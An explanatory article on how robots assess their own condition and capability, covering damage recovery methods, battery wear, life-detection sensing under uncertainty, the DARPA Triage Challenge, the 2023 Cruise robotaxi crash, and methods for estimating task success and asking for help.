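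Two conditions made the test after the damage easier. The robot started from the best of its 30 models of the intact body, and the program could change only the lengths of the limbs. The program could not represent a bent leg or a dead motor, and would presumably have chosen the leg length that best imitated the damage.

A robot like this can't compare its final model with its true shape, but it can check whether its candidate models agree. Across the 30 runs before the damage, greater disagreement tended to go with a larger error in the model, so disagreement gave the robot a weak indication of how wrong its model was. The rank correlation was 0.425, where 1 would mean that ranking the runs by disagreement gave the same order as ranking them by error.

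Koos and colleagues later tried their own version of the method on a six-legged robot with 18 motors, and it found no working gait, whether or not the robot was damaged. Some of the models had the wrong shape, and gaits that worked in simulation made the real robot fall or walk backwards. A run took about 250 minutes, nearly all of it computing. Koos and colleagues were presenting a rival method and ran each case only five times. They also say more time and more movements might have improved the models. Still, a method that worked with eight joints and simple damage may not extend easily to a complicated robot.

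### Watching the body with a camera

More recent self-models learn the body's shape from cameras. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, surrounded a robot arm with five depth cameras and recorded it in 7,888 poses. They trained a neural network to estimate the distance from any point in space to the arm's surface, given the joint angles. The points where this distance is zero form the predicted surface of the whole arm, which was accurate to about 1% of the workspace.

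To detect damage, the software compares the predicted shape with current camera images and with earlier images taken at the same joint angles. A large jump in the prediction error means something about the body has changed. The software then searches for the joint angles that best explain the shape in view. If one joint always appears to be at the same angle, whatever the command, its motor has probably failed. If all the angles match the commands but the shape still differs from the prediction, the body's structure has changed.

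Chen and colleagues tested one change of each kind. They unplugged a motor's data cable, which left a joint stuck at 90 degrees, and attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm. The software identified both changes correctly from a single 3D view. But it had only two explanations to choose from, and Chen and colleagues left combined damage for later work.

The researchers updated the model by continuing to train the network on 50 new poses, which took 8.13 minutes on one graphics processor. The error fell until the model matched the changed arm again, but they show this only as a curve, with no figure for how much of the accuracy returned.

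Five calibrated cameras are hard to move around with a robot. Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022), in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, used a single camera on a four-legged robot. One network used recent images and a proposed command to predict how the body would move. A second network used the images to estimate how it actually moved. When the researchers cut the end of the right hind leg in half, the robot veered to the right and the predicted motion diverged from the estimated motion.

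The robot then made random movements for about 30 minutes, recording 7,000 steps, and the researchers retrained the first network on them. The prediction error fell, though the paper again shows this only on a graph. The robot could then walk forward.

The retraining treated the second network's answers as correct, but that network used the same camera as the first. If the damage had also knocked the camera sideways, the robot might have learned a false model that agreed with its false measurements. Half an hour is also a long time for a damaged robot to move randomly near people.

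A later system needs only one ordinary camera, placed a metre from a robot arm. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) swapped a straight link for a bent one and retrained the model with 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new images. The predicted outline then lined up with the real arm again. The arm was black and blue against a plain background so that software could separate it by colour, which would be harder in most kitchens.

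### Soft parts that wear out quickly

Soft robots need this kind of adaptation more than most robots, because their actuators may last only hours or minutes in continuous use. The lattice tubes that Avtges and colleagues study lengthen or shorten as a motor twists them. A tube with one severed link still works, but it pushes back differently, so a robot that senses force from the tube's shape will misjudge what it is touching.

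Before any damage occurs, a network learns from cut and burned tubes how each kind of injury changes the forces. The software picks 30 representative conditions z from what the network has learned. For a measured shape P, each condition gives its own prediction W of the force, and the software combines them:

$$y(P)=\sum_{i=1}^{30}a_i\,W(P,z_i)$$

After damage, only the weights a need to change. The software refits them to about 30 seconds of new measurements, and the whole process takes 37 seconds for a single tube. When Avtges and colleagues made one cut at each possible height along the vertical struts, refitting the weights reduced the force-sensing error by 87% on average.

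They also built a wrist from six tubes and mounted it on a robot arm that had to slide along a curved surface by touch. The undamaged wrist stayed in contact for 85% of the path. With one tube burned and another cut, it failed before the end. After adaptation, it again stayed in contact for 85% of the path, averaged over three trials.

The weights describe how the tube now behaves, which is all the wrist needs to sense force, even though they don't show which link broke. But the software can find the weights only by comparing its predictions with a known force, either measured by a separate sensor or exerted by an object of known weight that the robot picks up. A robot whose only force sensor is the damaged wrist has to carry such an object or find one.

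### Recovering without a diagnosis

A robot could also skip the self-model and look for a behavior that still works. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, gave a six-legged robot a repertoire of about 13,000 gaits. They sorted gaits by the share of time each leg spends on the ground, using five levels from never to always, which allows 5⁶ or 15,625 combinations. For each combination, a program used a simulation of the intact robot to search for the fastest gait. The search took millions of simulated trials, but it is needed only once for each robot design.

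When the robot's speed drops, it tries a promising gait and measures the result, then revises its predictions for similar gaits. With one test and no measurement noise, the revision for another gait is

$$\text{new}=\text{old}+k\,(\text{measured}-\text{predicted})$$

where k is the similarity between the two gaits, from 0 to 1. Suppose a gait with a predicted speed of 0.32 m/s manages only 0.05. A close relative, with k = 0.8 and a prediction of 0.30, falls to about 0.08. A very different gait, with k = 0.1 and a prediction of 0.25, falls only to 0.22 and becomes the better choice for the next trial. One bad result can therefore rule out a whole family of gaits, such as all those that lean on a missing leg. The program also favours gaits whose speed is uncertain, so that it doesn't keep testing the same kind.

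These are the median speeds after adaptation, next to those of a standard gait that engineers designed by hand:

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | After adaptation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

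Across the four kinds of unrepaired damage, the robot took a median of 66 seconds and 8 trials to find a new gait. The slowest 5% of runs took more than 134 seconds. Cully and colleagues also tested a robot arm that had to drop a ball into a bin with its joints stuck or offset in 14 combinations. The arm usually adapted in under 30 seconds.

T-Resilience, by Koos and colleagues, is an earlier and slower method. It keeps the model of the undamaged body and learns where its predictions are unreliable. If the model predicts that a gait will cover 70 cm and the robot covers 20 cm, the mismatch is 50 cm. After 25 three-second tests, the software can estimate the mismatch for gaits it hasn't tried. It searches for gaits that are fast in the model and likely to have a small mismatch. Most of these don't use the damaged parts.

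Koos and colleagues tested a robot with an unpowered leg, a shortened leg, one missing leg (in two different positions) and two missing legs. The new gaits covered a median of 30 to 65 cm in three seconds, while the standard gait covered at most 26 cm. Each run took about 20 minutes, including roughly six minutes of movement. The hardest case was a missing hind leg, because about half the trial gaits tipped the robot over and the software learned nothing from them. In that case, five runs showed no clear advantage for T-Resilience over a simple local search.

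The old self-model also helped guard against measurement errors. The local search, which rewarded gaits for their measured speed, sometimes found ones that made the camera software greatly overestimate the distance covered. T-Resilience avoided these gaits because it also counts a measurement far above the model's prediction as a mismatch. Cully's robot also measured its speed with an onboard depth camera, so a method that chooses gaits by measured results alone could have the same weakness.

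### What is broken, or only what still works

Cully and colleagues argue against relying on diagnosis because self-monitoring sensors are expensive, designers can't foresee every kind of damage, and the diagnosis may be wrong. The HAKUTO-R lander crashed after its software diagnosed a working altimeter as faulty. Even a correct diagnosis doesn't give the robot a new way to walk. The experiments support this argument for walking, since the robot recovered most of its speed without any record of which leg was missing.

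A robot that recovers by choosing from a stored repertoire of behaviours needs at least one that still works after the damage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) notes, about a related method, that good behaviours survive damage mainly in complex machines such as humanoids and many-legged robots. A patient lift with one motor has no other way to lift if that motor fails. Researchers are still working on recovery without a stored repertoire, and *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) proposes a benchmark for it in soft robots.

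Cully's stopping rule ends the search when a gait reaches 90% of the best speed the program still predicts. Bad results lower that prediction, which also lowers the speed a gait must reach to end the search. The rule therefore finds roughly the best gait available, but it can't establish whether that gait is good enough for carrying soup. That requires a separate prediction of whether the robot will succeed at the task.

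The search doesn't start until damage affects performance. Suppose the soup robot's forearm could hold 100 newtons when new, but a crack has reduced this to 40. A 3 kg pot weighs about 30 newtons, so the robot carries it as well as before, and its performance gives no sign of the crack. If the old man then steadies himself on the arm, adding 15 newtons, it snaps.

A self-model would reveal the crack only if it changed the arm's shape or stiffness, and even then the reading could be ambiguous. Avtges and colleagues measured the stiffness of five lattice tubes when new, after one cut, and after repair with glue. The cut reduced stiffness by 9% to 18%. But three of the cut tubes and one of the repaired ones measured 0.30 newtons per millimetre, so stiffness alone couldn't show whether a cut link had been repaired.

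Some damage can harm bystanders without slowing the robot. A broken cover may expose a sharp edge, or a battery may overheat after a fall. A search that measures only speed will miss both, and the gait it rates best might swing the sharp edge at knee height. The trials are also a hazard for some robots, since a small six-legged robot can tip over a dozen times without hurting anyone, but a heavy care robot can't safely risk falling beside a patient's bed.

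Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016), in *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors*, point out that nothing in Cully's method prevents harmful trials. Their version also predicts how safe each behaviour is and steers the search away from those it expects to be unsafe. In simulation, a damaged humanoid using their version had fewer unsafe trials and crawled faster within the safe limits than it did with the original method. According to *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018), such methods are meant to avoid harming the robot. Protecting people would take further constraints, and a program can't include the sharp edge in a constraint if it has no estimate of where that edge is.

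Software can also mistake a slippery floor for a damaged leg. If the soup robot slows down on a wet floor, Cully's method may find a gait that copes, without needing to distinguish the floor from an injury. Cully and colleagues count this as a strength, and it is one while the robot stays on that floor. Back on dry carpet, the robot may continue to shuffle, because the shuffle still works and its speed hasn't dropped. It is worse if the software mistakes a cracked leg for a slippery floor, because the robot gets by with a new gait and nobody calls for a repair.

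Self-models can have the same error. A robot that retrains its model on a wet floor may treat the slipping as a property of its legs. Hu, Chen and Lipson's robot walked steadily over slippery scraps of paper, but that test didn't measure whether its damage alarm could distinguish paper from a broken leg. Bongard's first step suggests choosing a movement for which a slippery floor and a damaged leg would produce different results. The robot could lift each leg in turn and swing it in the air. A wet floor has no effect on a raised leg, while a weak motor or a missing foot would still change how the leg moves or how the body tilts.

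How much a robot has to know about its damage depends on the decision it faces. A rover on another planet has nobody nearby whom it could hurt or who could help it, so a gait that works may be nearly all that matters. A care robot has to decide whether to keep working beside people, so it needs some idea of what broke and whether the damage will get worse.

### Wear and remaining life

Gradual wear causes no sudden jump in prediction error. A self-model that retrains every night could absorb a loosening joint, much as a Kalman filter absorbs slow drift, so that its predictions always match the robot's movements. The software can detect the change only by comparing today's model with the one from when the robot was new. Avtges and colleagues didn't include wear in the damage their model represents, and they have only anecdotal evidence that their method can handle it.

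Engineers treat wear as a question about time. The remaining useful life of a part is how long it will last before some measurement passes a limit. If x is the measurement now, L is the limit and v is the rate of change, the simplest estimate is

$$\text{remaining life}=\frac{L-x}{v}$$

Suppose the soup robot's battery has fallen to 92% of its original capacity after 400 charges, and its owner will replace it at 80%. The battery loses 0.02 percentage points per charge, so the formula gives (80 − 92)/(−0.02), or 600 more charges. The formula assumes that the battery keeps aging at the same rate. Lithium batteries often fade slowly at first and then quickly, in which case 600 is too high.

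Programs that learn from other batteries can do better. In *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation* (2019), Severson, Attia and colleagues tested 124 lithium-ion cells that lasted between 150 and 2,300 charges. From the first 100 charges, when most cells had yet to lose any capacity, their best models predicted total life with an error of 9.1%, or 91 charges for a battery that lasts 1,000. If overestimates and underestimates were equally common, an owner who waited until the predicted last charge would be too late about half the time, so it makes sense to replace the battery earlier. The cells were all of one type and were fast-charged in a laboratory. A battery may age differently in a robot that works in a cold garage and sits uncharged all weekend.

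A robot also has to judge whether its current charge will last the trip, and wear elsewhere in the body can make that judgment wrong. Suppose the battery holds 50 watt-hours and the trip uses 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If energy use is normally distributed, the chance of running out is about 2%. If worn gears raise the average to 48 watt-hours, the chance rises to about 34%, even though the battery is healthy and its gauge is correct. Software that still assumes an average of 40 will estimate the risk at 2% and send the robot out.

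## Judging whether a person is present, hurt or alive

Suppose the soup robot's charge does last the trip, and it finds the old man slumped in his chair with his eyes closed, not answering. The robot has a small radar that can detect the rise and fall of a person's chest, but it detects no movement. The man may be dead, he may be breathing too lightly for this radar to detect, or the robot may have aimed it at the arm of the chair.

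"No sign of life" is evidence about the man only to the extent that the radar would have picked up any breathing. To interpret the reading, the software has to estimate how well its own sensor works in this room, at this distance and through this blanket, which is a self-assessment. Judging whether anyone is there at all also requires one. Glare makes an empty camera image poor evidence of an empty road, and if a car's sensors can't cover the ground under its bumper, they provide no evidence about whether someone is lying there.

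### What a negative reading is worth

Take a rescue robot at a collapsed building. Someone is lying under a slab, and before the robot takes a reading there is an even chance that the person is alive. The robot's sensor detects 90% of living people and wrongly reports life in 5% of the dead. If it reports nothing, the chance that the person is alive is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.10}{0.5\times0.10+0.5\times0.95}\approx0.10$$

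Now suppose the rubble weakens the signal, so that the sensor detects only 60% of living people. The same reading then leaves a chance of

$$\frac{0.5\times0.40}{0.5\times0.40+0.5\times0.95}\approx0.30$$

A robot whose software still uses the 90% figure will report a 10% chance of life when the true chance is 30%. The error is in its estimate of its own capability, even though its arithmetic is right and its sensor would pass any electrical test. The crew could abandon someone because of this error.

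Positive readings give little warning that the robot is missing survivors. When it reports life, the chance that the person is alive is 95% with the clear signal and 92% with the weak one. A crew that dug only where the robot reported life would find survivors about as often as it expected, and would have little reason to suspect the sensor. It would not discover the people the robot missed, because it would not dig where the robot reported nothing.

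Repeating the measurement can make the error worse. After three negative readings, a robot that assumes a 90% detection rate calculates about a 0.1% chance that someone is alive. If the true detection rate is 60%, the chance is about 7%. Both figures assume the readings are independent. If the same sheet of metal blocks the radar every time, the second and third readings add almost no information, and the robot should move before it tries again.

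The software can also include its doubt about the sensor in the calculation. If it gives even odds that the rubble has cut the detection rate to 60%, the average rate is 75%, and one negative reading leaves a 21% chance that the person is alive. For firmer evidence, the crew could test the sensor by having a rescuer lie behind a similar slab, or by placing a small device there that moves like a breathing chest. If the robot can't detect either one, a negative reading for the person under the slab means very little. A sensor that never reports signs of life would leave the chance at the initial 50%.

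### When to treat a person as alive

How low the chance has to be before a robot gives up depends on the costs of being wrong. Let L be the harm of leaving a living person, and W the harm of searching for someone who is dead. The earlier decision rule, applied to a person instead of a task, favours searching when the chance of life p satisfies

$$p>\frac{W}{W+L}.$$

If leaving a living person behind is 100 times as bad as a wasted search, the crew should search whenever the chance that someone is alive there is above about 1%. They should therefore search after a negative reading whether the remaining chance is 10% or 30%. To get below the threshold, they would need three independent negative readings with 90% detection, or six with 60% detection.

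For the old man in the chair, W is the cost of a needless ambulance call and L is the loss of his life. With almost any defensible values for these, the threshold is well below 1%, so the robot should call for help whatever its radar reading.

The sensor's true detection rate matters most when rescuers are scarce, because W then includes what they could have done elsewhere. Suppose the crew can dig at only one of two sites. The person at the first site has a 30% chance of being alive, but the robot wrongly estimates 10%. The crew therefore leaves that person behind and digs at the second site, where the chance of a survivor is only 20%.

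Medics face this choice after large accidents. In START, a common method for sorting casualties, a medic who finds an adult not breathing opens the airway and checks again, because a blocked airway could have hidden the sign of life. The medic tags the person as dead only if they still aren't breathing, and then moves on. Medics using this method accept that some people will die whom a full team might have saved.

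A person who can still be saved may also show no signs of life. In 1999 the Swedish doctor Anna Bågenholm became trapped under ice while skiing in Norway. Her heart stopped and her body cooled to 13.7 °C, but she recovered. Emergency doctors have a saying that nobody is dead until they are warm and dead. A radar, a thermal camera and a pulse sensor, all working perfectly, might have detected no sign of life in her.

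A sensible default is for a machine to presume that a person is alive until it has good evidence otherwise, and not to count a missing, old or doubtful reading as evidence. A rescue robot, for example, would report "no breathing detected through 40 cm of rubble" and leave a doctor to decide whether the person is dead. The drawback is that a robot that treats every heap of clothes as a survivor will send medics all over the site needlessly.

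### How machines sense breath, heartbeat and warmth

A life-sensing radar sends out radio waves and measures the phase of the echo, meaning where in its cycle the returning wave is. When the chest moves by a distance Δd towards the radar, the wave's path shortens by twice that distance, and the phase shifts by

$$\Delta\varphi=\frac{4\pi\,\Delta d}{\lambda}$$

where λ is the wavelength. Suppose breathing moves the chest by 5 mm and a heartbeat moves it by 0.3 mm. At a frequency of 24 GHz, the wavelength is 12.5 mm, so a breath shifts the phase by 288 degrees and a heartbeat by 17. Waves this short hardly get through concrete. Longer waves do better, but at 2 GHz a breath shifts the phase by only 24 degrees and a heartbeat by less than 2.

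The radar responds to its own movement in the same way. If a standing robot dog sways by 0.3 mm, the echo from a wall has the same phase shift as a heartbeat. If a worn leg joint makes the dog rock 18 times a minute, the wall's echo resembles that of a person breathing. Software can measure the sway and subtract it, but then the reading depends on the robot's estimate of its own condition.

Other sensors have different weaknesses:

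| Sensor | What it measures | What can hide a living person | What can imitate one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Movement of the chest | Metal, wet rubble, very light breathing | A fan, a rescuer walking past, the robot's own sway |
| Thermal camera | Surface temperature | A blanket, a window, cold skin, a very hot day | A warm engine, someone who died recently |
| Colour camera | Slight changes in skin colour with each pulse | Darkness, smoke, blood or dust on the face | Flickering light |
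| 3D camera | Movement of the chest | A thick coat, smoke | Cloth moving in the wind |
| Microphone | Speech, groans and breathing | Noise, or a person who is unconscious | A radio |
| Contact sensor | Pulse or the heart's electrical signals | Cold fingers with little blood flow, a poor grip | Trembling of the robot's hand |

A contact sensor avoids many of the problems of sensing from a distance, but the robot has to reach the person and press with the right force. The soup robot, whose wrist sensor reads 1 kg too low, could press much too hard on an injured hand.

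As with duplicate wrist sensors, one cause can stop several of these sensors from working at once. Smoke can block the view of both a colour camera and a 3D camera, so when neither detects anyone, that is hardly stronger evidence of an empty room than one camera would give. Radar and thermal cameras cope better with smoke. The software should therefore measure the air conditions and use them to decide how much weight to give each sensor.

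Accuracy measurements are much harder to find for disasters than for laboratories, where the volunteer is usually healthy and sitting still. After the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, rescuers used FINDER, a microwave device from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, to detect the heartbeats of four men under as much as 3 m of debris, and got them out. This shows that the method can work through real rubble. Calculating a detection rate would also require knowing how many living people the device missed, which is very hard to establish after an earthquake.

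### The DARPA Triage Challenge

The missing numbers are easier to get from staged disasters, because the organisers have a list of the casualties. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a three-year contest in which teams used drones and ground robots to find and assess people in staged disasters.

At the 2024 event, the robots had to stay at least 1 m from every casualty. According to DARPA's *Challenge Event 1*, teams had 20 to 30 minutes to report everyone's vital signs and injuries. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* gives the winning team, DART, 79, 61 and 106 points in its three runs and a final score of 92.5, which is the average of its two best runs. The runner-up's score fits the same rule, so the worst run apparently didn't count, though a poor run would matter to real casualties.

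The 2025 event was meant to be harder, with degraded sensing, casualties who walked around, and vital signs that changed. Teams gained points for each part of an injury they identified and lost points for wrong reports. According to DARPA's results, DART won again, with 536 points in one run and 192 in the other. Another team, UAS-DTU, scored 109 and 278 in the same runs, so neither run was harder for every team. A system's performance in one scenario was a poor guide to its performance in the next. Points aren't percentages, so these figures can't be used in the formula for the person under the slab.

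For the final in November 2026, DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* describes four tests that each isolate one job:

1. Find casualties within 15 minutes. Earlier finds are worth more, and false alarms reduce the score.
2. Assess severely injured people within 5 minutes, given their positions in advance.
3. Identify injuries, alertness and priority for evacuation.
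4. Measure heart rate and breathing rate from a distance, while casualties are more or less active.

The last test was optional. Teams that passed went on to scenarios with human medics, where smoke, fire and poor light could hide people indoors.

The scoring gives robots little incentive to answer "unknown". In the third and fourth tests, the score is the share of assessments that are correct, so missing and wrong answers both lower it. A robot that guesses has at least some chance of being marked correct. In a real disaster, a medic would much prefer "unknown" to a guess that someone has no pulse.

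RoboScout, a team from the University of Maryland, won the final, taking the main prize of $1.5 million and another $12,500 for accurately detecting vital signs (Herschbach, 2026, *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage*). Its drones and robot dogs carry colour and thermal cameras, radar and microphones, and mark casualties on a map on the medics' tablets. The dogs measured vital signs without contact. A camera under the gripper detected changes in facial colour with each heartbeat, and a 3D camera tracked the chest (UA.News, 2026, *У США університетська команда виграла $1,5 млн у конкурсі оборонного агентства*, a Ukrainian summary of an Ars Technica report).

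With RoboScout's help, medics found every casualty the organisers had placed, according to UA.News, while medics working without robots found about half. The team also identified three casualties who seemed stable but were getting worse from simulated internal bleeding. These results are impressive for finding people, but they don't include the error rate for heartbeats or how often a robot reported no breathing in someone who was breathing. Without that second rate, we can't judge how far to trust a reading of no breathing.

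RoboScout's operators also used manual control for nearly 40% of each run, although the machines could work alone. DARPA gave a 15-point bonus to systems that ran autonomously at least 60% of the time, so the team seems to have used about as much manual control as the bonus allowed. An operator who sees a door frame blocking the camera and moves the robot dog a step to the left is correcting a sensor problem that the robot may not be able to detect.

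*When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026) describes a rehearsal last summer with two dozen victims of a staged motorway pile-up. The robots searched for 10 minutes before the medics went in. Two of the victims were manikins that could talk and appeared to breathe, bleed and have a pulse, and the rest were actors. An actor with a painted wound still has a healthy pulse and can hold his breath only briefly, so testing the hardest case, a motionless person who may or may not be alive, depends on how lifelike the manikins are. Jeremy Pamplin, who runs the programme at DARPA, said teams trained their models mostly in simulated conditions and still need to check them against data from real trauma patients.

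Stephen Winchell, DARPA's director, said in Herschbach's report that the contest had "decisively proven" that human-machine teams do better than the alternatives. The comparison with unaided medics supports that claim for searches of a staged site. It is not yet known whether the vital-sign readings would be accurate for someone cold, bleeding and covered in dust.

### The Cruise crash

Unlike a rescue robot, which is looking for people, a robotaxi has to detect them while its software is handling other tasks. The clearest record of a machine failing to do this comes from a crash in San Francisco. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from two reports that Cruise, then a robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent.

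At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both cars set off. A woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the signal, and crossed the Cruise car's lane. The software predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived, and the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in front of it. She did leave the lane in time, but oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might collide.

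The Nissan hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Within a second, the Cruise software lost track of her, and it then recognised her only now and then. When she entered the Cruise car's lane, she was about 21.5 feet ahead and 0.78 seconds away. According to Exponent's analysis, the car would have avoided hitting her if it had braked at that moment. Instead it sped up slightly, commanded braking half a second later, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

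Cruise wrote in its summary of the reports that the car "unavoidably struck her". That would be fair to say of a human driver, since hardly anyone can brake in 0.78 seconds. Koopman points out that the industry promotes its cars as reacting faster than people, and this car had time to brake.

The car braked because its sensors detected something in the road that the software could not identify and treated as a possible person. The software was right to do this, but it stopped doing so after the impact. The left front wheel ran over the woman, and the car stopped with her underneath. By then the software had classified the crash as a side impact, which called for the car to pull over. A correct classification would have led to an emergency stop. The map also contributed because it didn't show that the car was already in the outermost lane.

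About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved again and dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were in view of the car's left side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. Staff at a remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over.

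Her body resisted the car's movement, and the left front wheel began to spin. The software registered the slip as a problem with the car's ability to move and switched to a degraded mode, which slowed the car to a halt 8.8 seconds after the impact. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The software never recognised that a person was under the car. She suffered severe injuries.

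### What the car got wrong about her, and about itself

Several of the errors were about the woman. The software did not predict that the Nissan would hit her, lost track of her when it did, and failed to identify her legs in its camera image. Better perception and prediction might have prevented these errors about the world.

The side-impact classification was an error about the car itself, because the software misjudged which part of the car had been struck. It inferred the point of impact from the positions of nearby objects just before the crash. But the car's bodywork largely hid the woman from its lidar, the laser scanners that measure distance, so her recorded position was wrong. The sensors were working, but the car's shape always caused this blind spot.

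Moving off was another error about itself. The software had no record of a person under the car, and by moving, the car in effect treated that as evidence that nobody was there. To see how weak the evidence was, suppose there was an even chance that the car had a person underneath it, and that its sensors would have recognised someone there 20% of the time, with no false alarms. Finding nobody then leaves a chance of

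$$\frac{0.5\times0.80}{0.5\times0.80+0.5}\approx0.44$$

These figures are invented, but much more favourable ones lead to the same decision. Even if the sensors could recognise 99% of people under the car, moving it would still carry about a 1% risk of dragging someone, which isn't worth taking to clear a traffic lane a few seconds sooner.

The software's diagnosis of the wheel slip was partly right. The car couldn't move as commanded, but the software treated the slip as a loss of control over the car's motion, when the cause was a trapped person. This mistake happened to help her, because the software responded to motion faults by stopping the car. If she had been lying clear of the wheels, they might not have slipped, and a rule about traction would not have protected her.

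Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so a routine check of the components would have passed. The software lacked a representation of how little the sensors could detect beneath the car, and a rule for acting on that limit. Koopman proposes a rule that after a collision, a car should move only if the position of every pedestrian and other vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who may be under the car. Otherwise, it should wait for remote staff.

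Koopman's rule applies whenever a car has just hit something that may be a person, and the software had presumed exactly that a moment earlier. Cruise employees thought it unrealistic to expect the car to track the pedestrian through such a crash, and the records include the phrase "insane hypothetical". They may have been right about the tracking, but the rule doesn't require anyone to foresee how a pedestrian could end up under a car.

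Waiting can also cause harm. Cruise cars had drawn heavy criticism for stopping in the road and getting in the way of traffic and emergency crews, and Koopman suspects this pressure influenced the decision to have them pull over on their own. Pulling over was supposed to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop. A stationary car can delay an ambulance, but collisions that may involve a pedestrian are rare, and remote staff were on the line within 5 seconds.

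What those people do next also matters. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did. Cruise first graded the crash as a minor collision, relying on the remote centre's description, and took two hours to upgrade it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software.

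Koopman had only the two reports to work from. Exponent's is heavily redacted in places, and he advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible. The errors described here are those that still appear in the reports.

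## How robots predict whether they will succeed

Suppose the soup robot has checked its sensors and arm and has located the old man. To decide whether to set off or ask for help, it still needs to estimate whether it will deliver the soup. Before lifting the pot, it can base this estimate only on simulations and records of earlier deliveries. On the way to the table, it can revise the estimate using readings that show how this delivery is going. Afterwards, it has to judge whether the delivery succeeded, and it adds that judgement to the records it uses for the next estimate.

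### Before the task: scoring simulated outcomes

Israelsen and colleagues divide a machine's confidence in its decisions into five factors, and call the framework factorized machine self-confidence (FaMSeC):

- **Alignment with intent:** did the software translate the user's instructions correctly?
- **Model quality:** does its model of the world predict what its sensors go on to measure?
- **Solver quality:** did the planner have enough computing time, and were its shortcuts good enough?
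- **Outcome assessment:** are the likely results acceptable, even if the model is right and the plan is good?
- **Past experience:** how did similar tasks turn out?

They work out solver quality and outcome assessment in detail, since these are the easiest to calculate. For outcome assessment, the software simulates the task many times and compares each result with a minimum that the user sets. Let G be the average amount by which the results beat the minimum, counting any result below it as zero. Let L be the average shortfall, counting any result above the minimum as zero. In its simplest form, the score is

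$$I_O=\frac{G-L}{G+L}$$

It runs from −1, when every simulated result falls short, to 1, when every result beats the minimum.

Suppose the soup is due within 10 minutes, and it arrives 3 minutes early in 80% of simulations and 6 minutes late in the other 20%. Then G is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and L is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so the score is 1.2/3.6, or about 0.33. If the old man wants his soup within 8 minutes, the margins become 1 minute early and 8 minutes late, and the score falls to about −0.33. The robot is still on time in 80% of simulations, so the score is not a probability of success. In one of Israelsen and colleagues' own examples, equal chances of gaining 25 and losing 5 give a score of about 0.67.

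They also warn that very different prospects can have the same score. A robot that is 1 minute early 75% of the time and 1 minute late 25% of the time scores 0.5. So does one that is 1 minute early 99% of the time and 33 minutes late 1% of the time. The score can therefore hide a rare but serious harm, such as a scald. They suggest, among other remedies, raising the margins to a higher power before averaging them. Squaring them leaves the first robot at 0.5 but lowers the second to −0.83.

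A robot can get a low score even when it plans well. Israelsen and colleagues simulated their self-driving doughnut truck 10,000 times, using the best possible plan for its model of the roads. The thieves caught the truck slightly more often than it reached its destination, so its score was below zero. More computing time would not have raised the score, but in another comparison, a road network with more escape routes did so considerably.

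All of these simulations use the machine's own model. If the soup robot's model includes a working wrist sensor, all thousand simulated deliveries will include one too, and the chafed cable will not affect the score. The model-quality factor is supposed to cover this kind of error, but it is one of the three factors that Israelsen and colleagues leave less developed.

### Asking for help when more than one plan is plausible

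Some robots use a large language model to turn spoken instructions into steps. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, give the example of a robot that hears "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A wrong guess could start a fire. Their method, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
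2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a set of past cases with known answers. Suppose the designers have 19 such cases and want the robot to be right at least 90% of the time. They note the probability that the model gave the correct option in each case, and set the cut-off at the second lowest, say 0.22. If the model then gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both pass, and the robot asks which one to use. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.08, the robot goes ahead with the plastic bowl.

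The reasoning is simple. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 19, the correct option's probability is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It falls below the cut-off only if it takes one of the lowest two places, which has a chance of 2 in 20. In general, with N past cases and an acceptable error rate ε, the designers compute 1 minus the probability of the correct option in each case, and sort the results from smallest to largest. If q is the result in position

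$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil,$$

the program keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

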